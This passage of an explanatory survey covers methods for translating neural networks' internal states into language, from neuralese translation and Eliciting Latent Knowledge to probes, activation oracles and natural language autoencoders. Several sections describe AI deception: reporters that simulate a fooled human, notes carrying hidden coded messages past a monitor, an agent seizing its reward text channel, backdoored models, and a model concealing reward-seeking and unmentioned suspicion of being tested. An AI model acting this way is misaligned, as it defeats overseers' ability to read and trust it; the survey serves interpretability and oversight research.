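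They also disagreed about how much of the state could be translated. Cannell expected brains and networks to form similar concepts from similar data, because there are few good ways to organise it. His evidence was that the visual cortex and machine vision systems start by learning much the same filters. Sotala answered that this assumes both that the same organisation suits cells and computers and that evolution brought the brain close to the best one. He doubted the second assumption for recent activities such as abstract mathematics. If he is right, an AI could have useful concepts that people have no words for.

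### Phrases that produce the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, found a way to translate between vector messages and natural language without paired examples. They worked with agents that cooperate by sending each other these messages. Each agent is a recurrent network with a state of 256 numbers, and each message has 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their destinations without colliding. Nobody tells the agents what the messages should mean. Andreas and colleagues call the resulting code "neuralese", and say that a vector and a phrase mean the same thing if they would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

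That belief is a probability distribution:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

Here z is the message, x_a is what the speaker observes and x_b is what the listener observes. By Bayes' rule, β is proportional to p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b), so calculating it requires knowing how likely the speaker is to send z in each situation. For the agents, this comes from a network trained to imitate their messages. For people, it comes from a model fitted to human descriptions or to records of people playing the same game. The mismatch between a message z and a possible translation z′ is

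q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))]

D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) log(β(x_a) / β′(x_a)), summed over every x_a

The average, E, gives more weight to situations in which speakers are likely to use both messages. If the two beliefs are always the same, q is 0. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose a robot sends a vector about a carrot that is equally likely to be in the fridge, the freezer or the drawer, and the listener has no other information. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

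| Message | Fridge | Freezer | Drawer | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's vector | 45% | 45% | 10% | |
| "Somewhere cold" | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.03 |
| "Somewhere in here" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.15 |
| "In the fridge" | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.75 |

The method chooses "somewhere cold". It rates "in the fridge" as worse than a phrase that conveys nothing, because the vector gives no reason to prefer the fridge to the freezer. A more conventional method would choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the robot sends the vector, which could well be "in the fridge".

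Andreas and colleagues also considered matching what the listener does instead of what the listener believes. They rejected this because it can favour false translations. In their example, the listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones, but the only words available are "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. When the shape is a large hexagon, "few" is the only word that guarantees the right lever, although it is the wrong description.

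Matching beliefs still limits the harm to performance. For a simplified game with one message and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that if q is at most D, a rational listener who acts on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. This guarantee is weak unless the translation is very close. With "somewhere cold", the listener could lose about a quarter of the maximum reward. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 would require q to be at most 0.00125.

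They tested the method on games about colours, birds and driving. A simulated human listener received a translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would be right half the time. The simulated listener agreed with real people's judgments 77% to 83% of the time.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, untranslated | 100% | 95% | 85% |
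| Person to simulated person, untranslated | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated person, matching beliefs | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Agent to simulated person, most likely phrase | 72% | 57% | 45% |

For colours, the translated vectors were slightly more informative than people's own words, which suggests that the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart. For driving, the translations were only a little better than guessing, though another agent could use the same vectors to identify the situation 85% of the time. Most of that information was lost in translation, which may be partly because the available phrases came from players who could use at most three words per message.

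Translating human messages into vectors had a modest effect on behaviour. When an agent drove alongside a replay of a human player and received that player's translated messages, its average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for two agents that shared a code. It completed 67% of the games, compared with 64% for random translations.

The method translates what the agents send, but they may remember much more than that. According to an appendix to *Translating Neuralese*, the network that calculates beliefs does not receive the 256-number state. The method also assigns every vector a phrase, even when none fits, so a reader would need to see q as well. Andreas and colleagues suggest extending the approach to any network in which one part encodes information for another part to decode. A recurrent state could then be treated as a message from one step to the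 next, but calculating q would require sampling the situations that the state might describe. Such sampling is easy in a game but much harder for a robot in a real kitchen.

A follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), represents the meaning of a recurrent network's messages by their truth conditions. The network has to pick out certain objects in a scene. A message vector and a phrase are equivalent if, across many scenes, the vector leads the decoder to select the objects that the phrase describes.

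### One representation for world and text

In 2019 Charlie Steiner described a scheme for giving an AI goals in English, in an online post that he called a post-mortem. The AI would represent the world and sentences about the world in a single latent space, which is a space of internal vectors. If O is an observation, S is the internal state and T is a text, it would learn four functions:

(O_t, S_t) → S_{t+1}

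(O_t, S_t) → O_{t+1}

S → T

T → S

The first two functions could be recurrent networks that follow the world from step to step. The last two, which translate between the state and a short piece of text, would not be recurrent, because the way one sentence follows another differs from the way the world changes. Steiner pointed out that the functions can be combined, so that (O_t, S_t) → T_{t+1} describes the next state in words. The function T → S would let a person specify a state by describing it, which neither Cannell's commentary nor an ordinary probe does.

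The AI could do much of its learning without examples that pair sentences with observations. It would compress observations into S and reconstruct them, and do the same with sentences. Steiner hoped that the patterns shared by language and the world would make the two encodings correspond, so that the AI would need fewer paired examples. He still wanted some, because without them the AI might settle on a different correspondence from the one people intend.

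Steiner wanted to describe a good future in English and have the AI choose actions that would bring it about. A commenter objected that an agent rewarded for the text "you did what we wanted" could take control of the channel that supplies the text. Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem and traced it to the paired examples. A person types the text in those examples, so the most accurate way to predict the text is to predict what that person will type.

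He replied that training on unpaired data would counteract this. If the AI filled the text channel with claims that human values were satisfied, the resulting state would still look like one that people describe as an AI tampering with its text channel. But he conceded that, with unlimited computing power, the training would also discover how the text is physically produced, and he had not worked out whether that mattered. The problem affects readers as well as goals, because S → T may learn either to describe the world or to predict what an annotator would type.

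Another commenter thought that existing theory could do more than Steiner's scheme. The AI could parse language into event semantics, a form of logic based on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, and reason about the result with its knowledge base. Davidson treated a sentence about an action as a statement about an event. "Ana put the carrot in the fridge" might become four facts, and a rule could then derive where the carrot is:

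```
putting(e1)
agent(e1, ana)
object(e1, carrot)
destination(e1, fridge)

in(X, Y) ← putting(E), object(E, X), destination(E, Y)
```

(The rule doesn't account for someone moving the carrot later.) A person could follow every step from the sentence to the conclusion. However, the parser translates what people say into logic, not what a network has learned. If the AI also has a recurrent state, the parser does not translate it.

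### Graphs with vector content

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2021 that AI systems should store knowledge in a form between symbols and plain vectors. His "quasilinguistic neural representations" are graphs whose parts can be vectors instead of words. An ordinary knowledge graph can record that a carrot is in the fridge. In Drexler's version, the carrot's node could also have a vector describing its appearance and freshness in more detail than words could.

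These graphs would be in a large store outside the network, and the network would look up the relevant ones by comparing vectors. Drexler finds it implausible that training a model with a trillion parameters is the best way to store the 824th digit of pi. He also thinks an external store would be easier to correct, because changing one part of it would be rather like editing a statement. If many systems shared the store, a correction would reach all of them.

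He expected that some graphs would translate into English with a little loss, and that people could explain others at least in outline. In the worst case he considered plausible, a reader could tell that a graph was about, for example, stars and not molecules, but would understand little of its content.

One commenter raised an objection he called "conservation of computation". Suppose a network performs impressively using representations nobody understands. If designers force it to store its knowledge as simple, readable graphs and it performs just as well, it is probably still doing the mysterious computation in whatever parts they left unconstrained. Drexler replied that his store was meant to complement opaque networks, which systems would still need for skills such as fluent conversation. Each system could have roughly the capacity its task required, which would affect where it kept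 its knowledge.

Drexler reported no experiments. The results for GATA support the objection to some extent, because its state could carry information that its graph left out. But GATA's training did little to make each entry in the graph match its name, and Drexler suggests that training could be designed to favour readable graphs. Even then, a reader would see which things were related but would still need a bridging map to interpret the vectors.

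### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, that having a network's state and many correct answers to questions about it may not be enough to train a truthful translator.

In their example, an AI called the SmartVault protects a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's video and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft to predict correctly that the camera will show the fake. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People train the reporter on cases that they can judge with confidence from the video and the actions.

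Two very different reporters could learn to give the right answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator would answer "Is the diamond in the room?" by searching these points for the diamond and reporting whether it was in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

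| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | no | no | yes |
| A robber clumsily covers the camera and takes it | no | no | yes |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | no | yes | no |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on all the training examples, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. If a person labels even one example wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. A reasoning shortcut also gets every training answer right for the wrong reason, but a few correct labels can be enough to expose it. The labelers can't provide such labels here because they can't tell that the diamond is a fake.

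Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would distinguish a reporter that translates the system's internal state from one that simulates a human observer. A person could operate the vault, deliberately fool the camera and then label the result. An observer might overlook the trick, so a reporter that simulated the observer would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough human might consider every trick that a human operator could devise, though it would still miss one that depended on physics no human understands.

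AI assistants could teach people more, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training it. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But that model may have no concept of a diamond, in which case they couldn't answer the original question.

Penalties during training could also favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues describe a way around each of the five they consider:

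| What to penalise | Why this should count against the human simulator | How it could still be preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor may be so large that translating it is even more complex |
| Computing time | It has to work through human reasoning for each question | This may be quick for the questions used in training |
| Use of results from late in the prediction | It depends on the finished video | What a person will believe may be clear before the truth is |
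| Compatibility with many predictors | It needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | It can check for the intended predictor and otherwise answer nonsense |
| Inconsistent answers across situations | It treats each situation separately | It may learn to keep its stories consistent |

They consider penalizing computing time more promising than penalizing complexity, because the predictor has already done computation that a direct translator could reuse.

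Christiano and colleagues trained no reporters, and they reject a strategy if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a real reporter would become a human simulator, and they find it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. The argument does show that a reporter's good score on questions people can answer is weak evidence of how it will do on questions people can't answer.

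The earlier proposals face this problem to different degrees. Cannell's commentary and Steiner's S → T both depend on people's judgments or descriptions, so they could learn to simulate a human. The method in *Translating Neuralese* largely avoids the problem, because the game supplies the true situation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published in 2022 after a contest for solutions, discusses a similar idea, training reporters in realistic simulations where the truth is known. The center doubts that such simulations would be realistic enough, and that a reporter that is honest in a simulation would necessarily stay honest in the real world.

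Another entry, by Abram Demski, would test a reporter by making the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question. Researchers would then run the predictor onward from the edited state and check that the reporter's other answers changed sensibly. The Alignment Research Center describes a dishonest reporter that could pass this test. It simulates a human as long as one part of the state looks normal. If someone changes that part, the reporter interprets the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose that the diamond is gone", and gives the answers a person would give on that assumption. All its answers would be plausible, even though the edit had nothing to do with the predictor's information about the diamond. An edit is therefore better evidence if it changes the system's behavior as well as the reporter's answers.

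### Notes that the system has to use

Hoagy Cunningham entered a proposal that makes the system depend on its own translation. As *ELK Sub—Note-taking in internal rollouts* (2022) describes it, an AI plans by simulating the future in its internal state. During training, it must occasionally convert this state into a note in human language, and then continue the simulation from the note alone. If f is the ordinary update and a_t is the planned action, the two kinds of step are

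h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t)

h_{t+1} = f(decode(rewrite(encode(h_t))), a_t)

"Encode" turns the AI's internal state into a note, and "decode" turns the note back into a state. Before decoding, a separate model called the Synonymizer rewrites the note in different words, or as a picture, while preserving its meaning. This should prevent the AI from hiding information in its choice of words. The AI also trains on videos with written descriptions of what comes next, so that it benefits from reading language as people do. In normal use, it would still write notes but wouldn't have to continue from them.

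This proposal favours the direct translator only when the truth affects something that the AI has to predict or achieve. Suppose that a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steals the real one, and the picture later tears. If the note says only that the diamond is safe, as a fooled human would believe, the AI can't predict the tear. A true note leads to a better prediction. But if the picture never tears and nobody ever checks the vault, both notes lead to the same correct prediction about the camera, so training doesn't favour the true one.

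Even then, the AI may not have to tell the reader the truth. The Alignment Research Center grouped the proposal with others that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI (here, the system itself). The center's main objection to the group is that the answers can carry hidden messages. A reporter that can't use special wording can still choose what to claim about things that people can't check. In an extreme case, it could write a note that the diamond is safe and add invented details about the far side of the moon that encode information about the picture for the AI. The Synonymizer would preserve those details because they are part of the note's meaning. Twenty such yes-or-no details could encode more than a million different messages.

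Cunningham's system would delete statements unrelated to the task, such as those about the moon. However, the center argued that relevant details can also be impossible to check, especially if someone may have tampered with the camera. It counted this as an additional pessimistic assumption, because an efficient code of this kind may not always exist. The center gave the proposal a prize, and Cunningham agreed that hidden information was the proposal's biggest flaw.

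In another strategy from the contest, the predictor sends its state, translated into human terms, to an AI that reasons as a person would, and then uses the result. The predictor should benefit from describing the situation accurately. But it could also describe an imaginary room where everything depends on the output of a computer in the corner. The second AI would then do whatever calculation the predictor needed, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

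To prevent hidden messages, Cunningham proposed training several AIs to read one another's notes. They should agree on the ordinary meaning of the words, but each would probably develop its own code, which the others couldn't read. With enough training together, however, they could also agree on a code. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* (2022) tries to prevent this by checking each AI's notes against saved earlier versions of that AI and a second one. Training penalises any passage that either saved version would have been unlikely to write, so a code could spread only if both developed the same one. Cunningham acknowledged that the AIs would still have the machinery to hide information, and that codes might quickly return whenever the penalty was removed.

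Comparing two AIs would not remove a mistake they share. If both learned to write what a person would believe, they would agree that the diamond was safe whenever a person would think so. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about training several reporters and selecting those that agree. If training already favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to benefit them most.

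Cunningham raised two further problems. The AI may leave a reason out of its note because human language can't express it. He suggested adding a few non-linguistic bits to each note and studying what they meant, since the AI would probably use them for the most important information it couldn't put into words. The conversion may also lose so much detail that the AI learns a separate, less capable way of working from notes. The notes would then show only how it behaves when it has to rely on them. In normal use it could ignore them, so changing a note would have no effect on what it does.

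Cunningham planned to test the defence against hidden messages, first on networks that compress pictures of faces and then on agents in simple games, but reported no results. Researchers have since trained natural language autoencoders, which also turn a network's activations into text and back.

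## Trained readers of activations: probes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A trained reader takes a network's activations as input and outputs facts or sentences about them. People can build one even for a system with no readable part. The simplest reader is a probe, which can answer only the question it was trained on. A natural language autoencoder produces whole paragraphs without being given a question.

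### Decoding logical facts

Language models may keep track of facts that a text implies but never states. For example, if a chest contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is empty. Li, Nye and Andreas looked for such facts in two transformers, BART and T5, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They used written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers (the Alchemy dataset) and transcripts of simple TextWorld games. After training the models further on these texts, they froze the weights and trained a probe on the activations.

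To test a statement such as "the chest is open", the probe combines two vectors. One comes from running the statement through the model, and the other is the average of the activations at the words in the text that mention the chest. A linear function of the two classifies the statement as true, false or unknown. Li and colleagues kept the function linear so that the probe could extract facts the model had already computed but could not compute them itself.

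The table shows how often the probe got every fact right about a single item (a beaker, an object or a pair of objects) and about the whole situation:

| Source of the answer | Alchemy, one item | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, one item | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
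| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The trained models clearly carry information about the current situation, though in Alchemy the probe did only about 10 points better on single beakers than it did on a model with random weights. Because small errors add up, nearly half of the T5 probe's complete lists of facts in TextWorld contained a mistake, even though it got about 97% of single items right.

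Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use the information the probe finds. They wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers, but each text emptied a different one. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part that described the beaker emptied in the second text with the corresponding part from the second text's activations. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty, so the model should not go on to pour from either. T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original sets of activations. BART reached 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

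This is good evidence that the activations at those words affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the probe, because the swap replaced whole vectors and not just the direction the probe reads. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the models' mistakes in writing come from mistakes in their representation of the situation. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), by contrast, tested what language models predict instead of what a probe can decode. Its results suggested that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it.

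A probe also has to read activations at the right words. In Alchemy, the activations at the words describing one beaker revealed almost nothing about the others. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects moving between boxes, and found that Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently gather information about the contents of all the boxes at the last word. A transformer does not need to, because it can attend to the earlier words.

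The probe in these experiments judges statements that someone has already written. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, wanted to get the statements themselves out of the activations. Suppose that a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." A probe could detect both names and both jobs without revealing who does which, just as the patterns for *carrot* and *fridge* don't reveal whether the carrot is in the fridge. A propositional probe therefore has two steps. It first identifies the names and properties at individual words, and then it determines which ones the model has bound together. The output is a set of atoms that could go straight into a knowledge base:

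```
WorksAs(Greg, nurse)
WorksAs(Laura, physicist)
```

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They also worked in three situations where the model's own answers contradicted the text: when the input contained a prompt injection (text meant to hijack the model), when the model had a backdoor that made it misbehave, and when gender bias distorted its answers. For example, a biased model might answer that Laura is the nurse, while the probe correctly outputs that she is the physicist.

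Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent their input faithfully but report it unfaithfully. An inspector could treat a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning. But the probe may not have found the model's belief, because the model represented the right fact and didn't use it when it answered. The probes also cover only a fixed list of predicates and properties. If the list has no predicate for where people live, the probes can't report that Greg lives in Rome.

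### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle avoids the fixed list by letting people ask questions in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the language model they want to inspect. They run the original model on a text and record some of its activations. They then give the copy, the oracle, a prompt that contains a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never sees the original text. After its second layer, a program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

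h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle gets the direction of the recorded activation but not its original length.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the original model received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, which can be made from any text, it predicts up to 20 words or word pieces that came just before or after the ones whose activations were recorded.

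Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in the text, so the oracle had to find it in the activations. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, where models followed secret instructions, the corresponding figures were 59% and 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks.

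An oracle that is right 21% of the time is a useful source of guesses, but its wrong answers may be as fluent as its right ones. The question can also prompt a made-up answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

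Such answers may also reveal nothing beyond the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by having one model reconstruct the input text from the activations and another answer the questions from the reconstruction. On half of the tasks, this did as well as asking a model about the activations directly. High scores on those tasks may therefore show only that the activations contain the text, which an inspector usually has already. This objection doesn't apply to the secret words, because they were never in the text.

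### From activation to English and back

An inspector who doesn't know what to ask needs a reader that works without questions. Nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions from which to train one, a problem that Cannell's proposal for a running commentary never solved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, train a natural language autoencoder without such a set. Each round of training goes like this:

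1. The model under inspection reads a text, and a program records its activation h at one word and one layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h and produces a vector ĥ. This copy has only the layers up to the one that produced h.
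4. The program measures the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns to reduce it, and the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that lead to smaller distances.

The loss is the average of this distance, and the usual score compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

score = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

A score of 0 means the descriptions do not help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

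The loss doesn't require z to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text stayed garbled while the score rose. They therefore first train both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to ordinary English for the rest of training. No person judges whether the descriptions are true, so training doesn't directly reward either true descriptions or ones that people would believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, training might reward the reporters for descriptions that people would believe.

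The two copies could also develop a private code, as Cunningham feared a system might do in notes to itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to get most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also edit the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and sometimes produced odd lines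 such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and editing the activation to match, made odd numbers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading. The vector added to the activation carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The test would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a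 leaning towards certain numbers.

Descriptions have also led researchers to causes they could confirm by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, which suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this.

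The most important claim for safety is that descriptions can reveal when a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses generally fell when the researchers made the test questions more realistic.

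These results fit the claim, but Šekrst and Geld point out that they would also fit a state that merely registers artificial wording or a benchmark's format. On one test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions indicated. The 50 sampled points covered only a small part of each long response, so the absence of a flag isn't evidence that the model didn't register a possible test.

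### Identifying an activation without describing it

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text. One quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring words.

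A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true. Suppose a network has just read that the carrot is in the fridge, and the verbaliser writes "a parsnip is in the fridge". If the reconstructor turns this false description into nearly the right vector, the score is high. Someone matching the description to one of a thousand activations, most of them from texts about subjects like chess and tax law, would probably also choose correctly. Conversely, "the network is processing text" is true of every activation, so it doesn't help to pick one out.

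Chalnev, who developed nearly the same method independently, found this pattern in an experiment with the language model Qwen3-8B. His online post *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes turning 1,000 activations into text and back. In 95.7% of cases, the reconstruction was closer to its own original than to any other. But for a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was of Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the high figure mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

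He also compared the descriptions with linear probes. He gave the model sums such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation from the position just before the answer. The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the correct answer was. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time on problems of medium difficulty, so the activations contained information that the verbaliser's descriptions left out. The descriptions identified the language of a text with 51% to 55% accuracy, little better than chance. Adding other languages to the training text raised this to between 79% and 86%.

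A correct description isn't conclusive either. If the verbaliser can guess the original sum from the activation, it can work out and write down the answer itself. Chalnev points out that nobody could then tell whether the model under inspection had already computed the answer.

Šekrst and Geld compare the reconstruction score with the older standard of changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers thought it did this by first representing Texas. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have had this effect. In an autoencoder, the reconstructor that checks the descriptions was trained with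 the verbaliser that writes them, so the check is less independent. Šekrst and Geld admit that the older standard also has problems, since it takes a lot of work for each prompt and the features come from a second model built to imitate the first.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truly. He argues that training rewards the verbaliser for helping its partner rebuild one activation, whereas an inspector must decide which of several possible accounts of that activation is true. Training does not require a description to rule out false accounts.

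His experiment used the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder as a stand-in for the inspector. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The true account was the verbaliser's description. In the easy version, the competing accounts described activations from other conversations. In the hard version, they were fluent copies of the true account with one claim changed to something that wasn't in the conversation.

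| Rival accounts | How often the true account won |
|---|---|
| Descriptions from other conversations | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| The same description with one false claim | 60.2%, with a standard error of 6.7 points (n = 35) |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the second result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to a little over 70%. Even the top of that range would be a poor result, because the test was designed to be easy. The reconstructor compares each account with the real activation, which a human inspector can't do.

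A likely explanation for the failure is that a single claim barely affects the reconstruction, so training does little to correct it. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. A private code doesn't explain the failure, because when an uninvolved model reworded the true accounts, their vectors moved by only 2.1% of the distance to an account of a different activation.

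One weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï assumes the verbaliser's own descriptions are true. Such descriptions often contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between a false account and a slightly more false one. He also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Inspectors most need claims about what the model intends or expects, but nobody has known correct answers to compare those claims with.

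Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four open models on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbaliser. Its descriptions named the target word, here "queen", in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. These vectors came from no real text, so the verbaliser can't have succeeded by reconstructing a source text. It evidently responds systematically to the vector's direction, at least for the topic of a single word. The test doesn't cover claims that relate several things, such as who gave the apples to whom.

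*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, a reader that proposes many phrases and then scores each one against the original activation. For instance, a model completing "The boundary around an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light" should represent "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". Averaged over five models, one version of Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of such problems, and another for 54.5%. When the researchers included the right phrase among the candidates, the figure rose to at least 80% for every model, so most failures came from not proposing it. Swapping one concept's vector for another's also shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. But the output is only a ranked list of concepts and doesn't show how they are related.

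### Fewer invented details

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce false claims by rewarding correct details. Their method, AVPO, trains a model to reconstruct a short source text from a single activation. The model writes eight versions for each activation. A program scores each version by how well another model can use it to answer questions about the gist and details, and by how many names and numbers match the source. Training then makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. The model writing the versions never sees the questions, so they can't prompt it to make up an answer.

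The table below shows the results with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how many outputs were heavily repetitive, which the researchers measured only for AVPO.

| Reader | Gist | Details | Heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 38.0% | 46.5% | |
| Strongest earlier method | 45.4% | 53.1% | |
| AVPO before the rewards | 41.5% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| AVPO after four rounds of rewards | 59.3% | 62.4% | 28.4% |
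| The same, with a smaller model as the reader | 62.5% | 62.3% | 36.6% |

The rewards clearly helped, but the best readers still scored only about 62% on details, in texts of at most 64 tokens. The language model that supplied the rewards also graded these results, which may have inflated AVPO's scores. In a separate test on clinical summaries with a different grader, AVPO invented patients' names far less often than the readers trained to answer questions.

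AVPO's rewards measure agreement with the source text rather than with the inspected model's representation of it. Suppose that a text places the carrot in the fridge, but the model represents it as being in the freezer. An accurate description of the model's state would place the carrot in the freezer, but AVPO's rewards favour a description that places it in the fridge. The probes that Li and colleagues trained on Alchemy and TextWorld have the same limitation, because their labels describe the true situation. Such readers may therefore be least reliable when the model is mistaken.

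Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, kept the reconstruction method but let it use activations from several layers and words at once. This and other changes led to fewer false claims. They also designed tests closer to an inspector's work, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model or whether its output contained an undisclosed fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse, so a rising reconstruction score does not reliably mean that the descriptions are becoming more useful.

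### Reading a recurrent state

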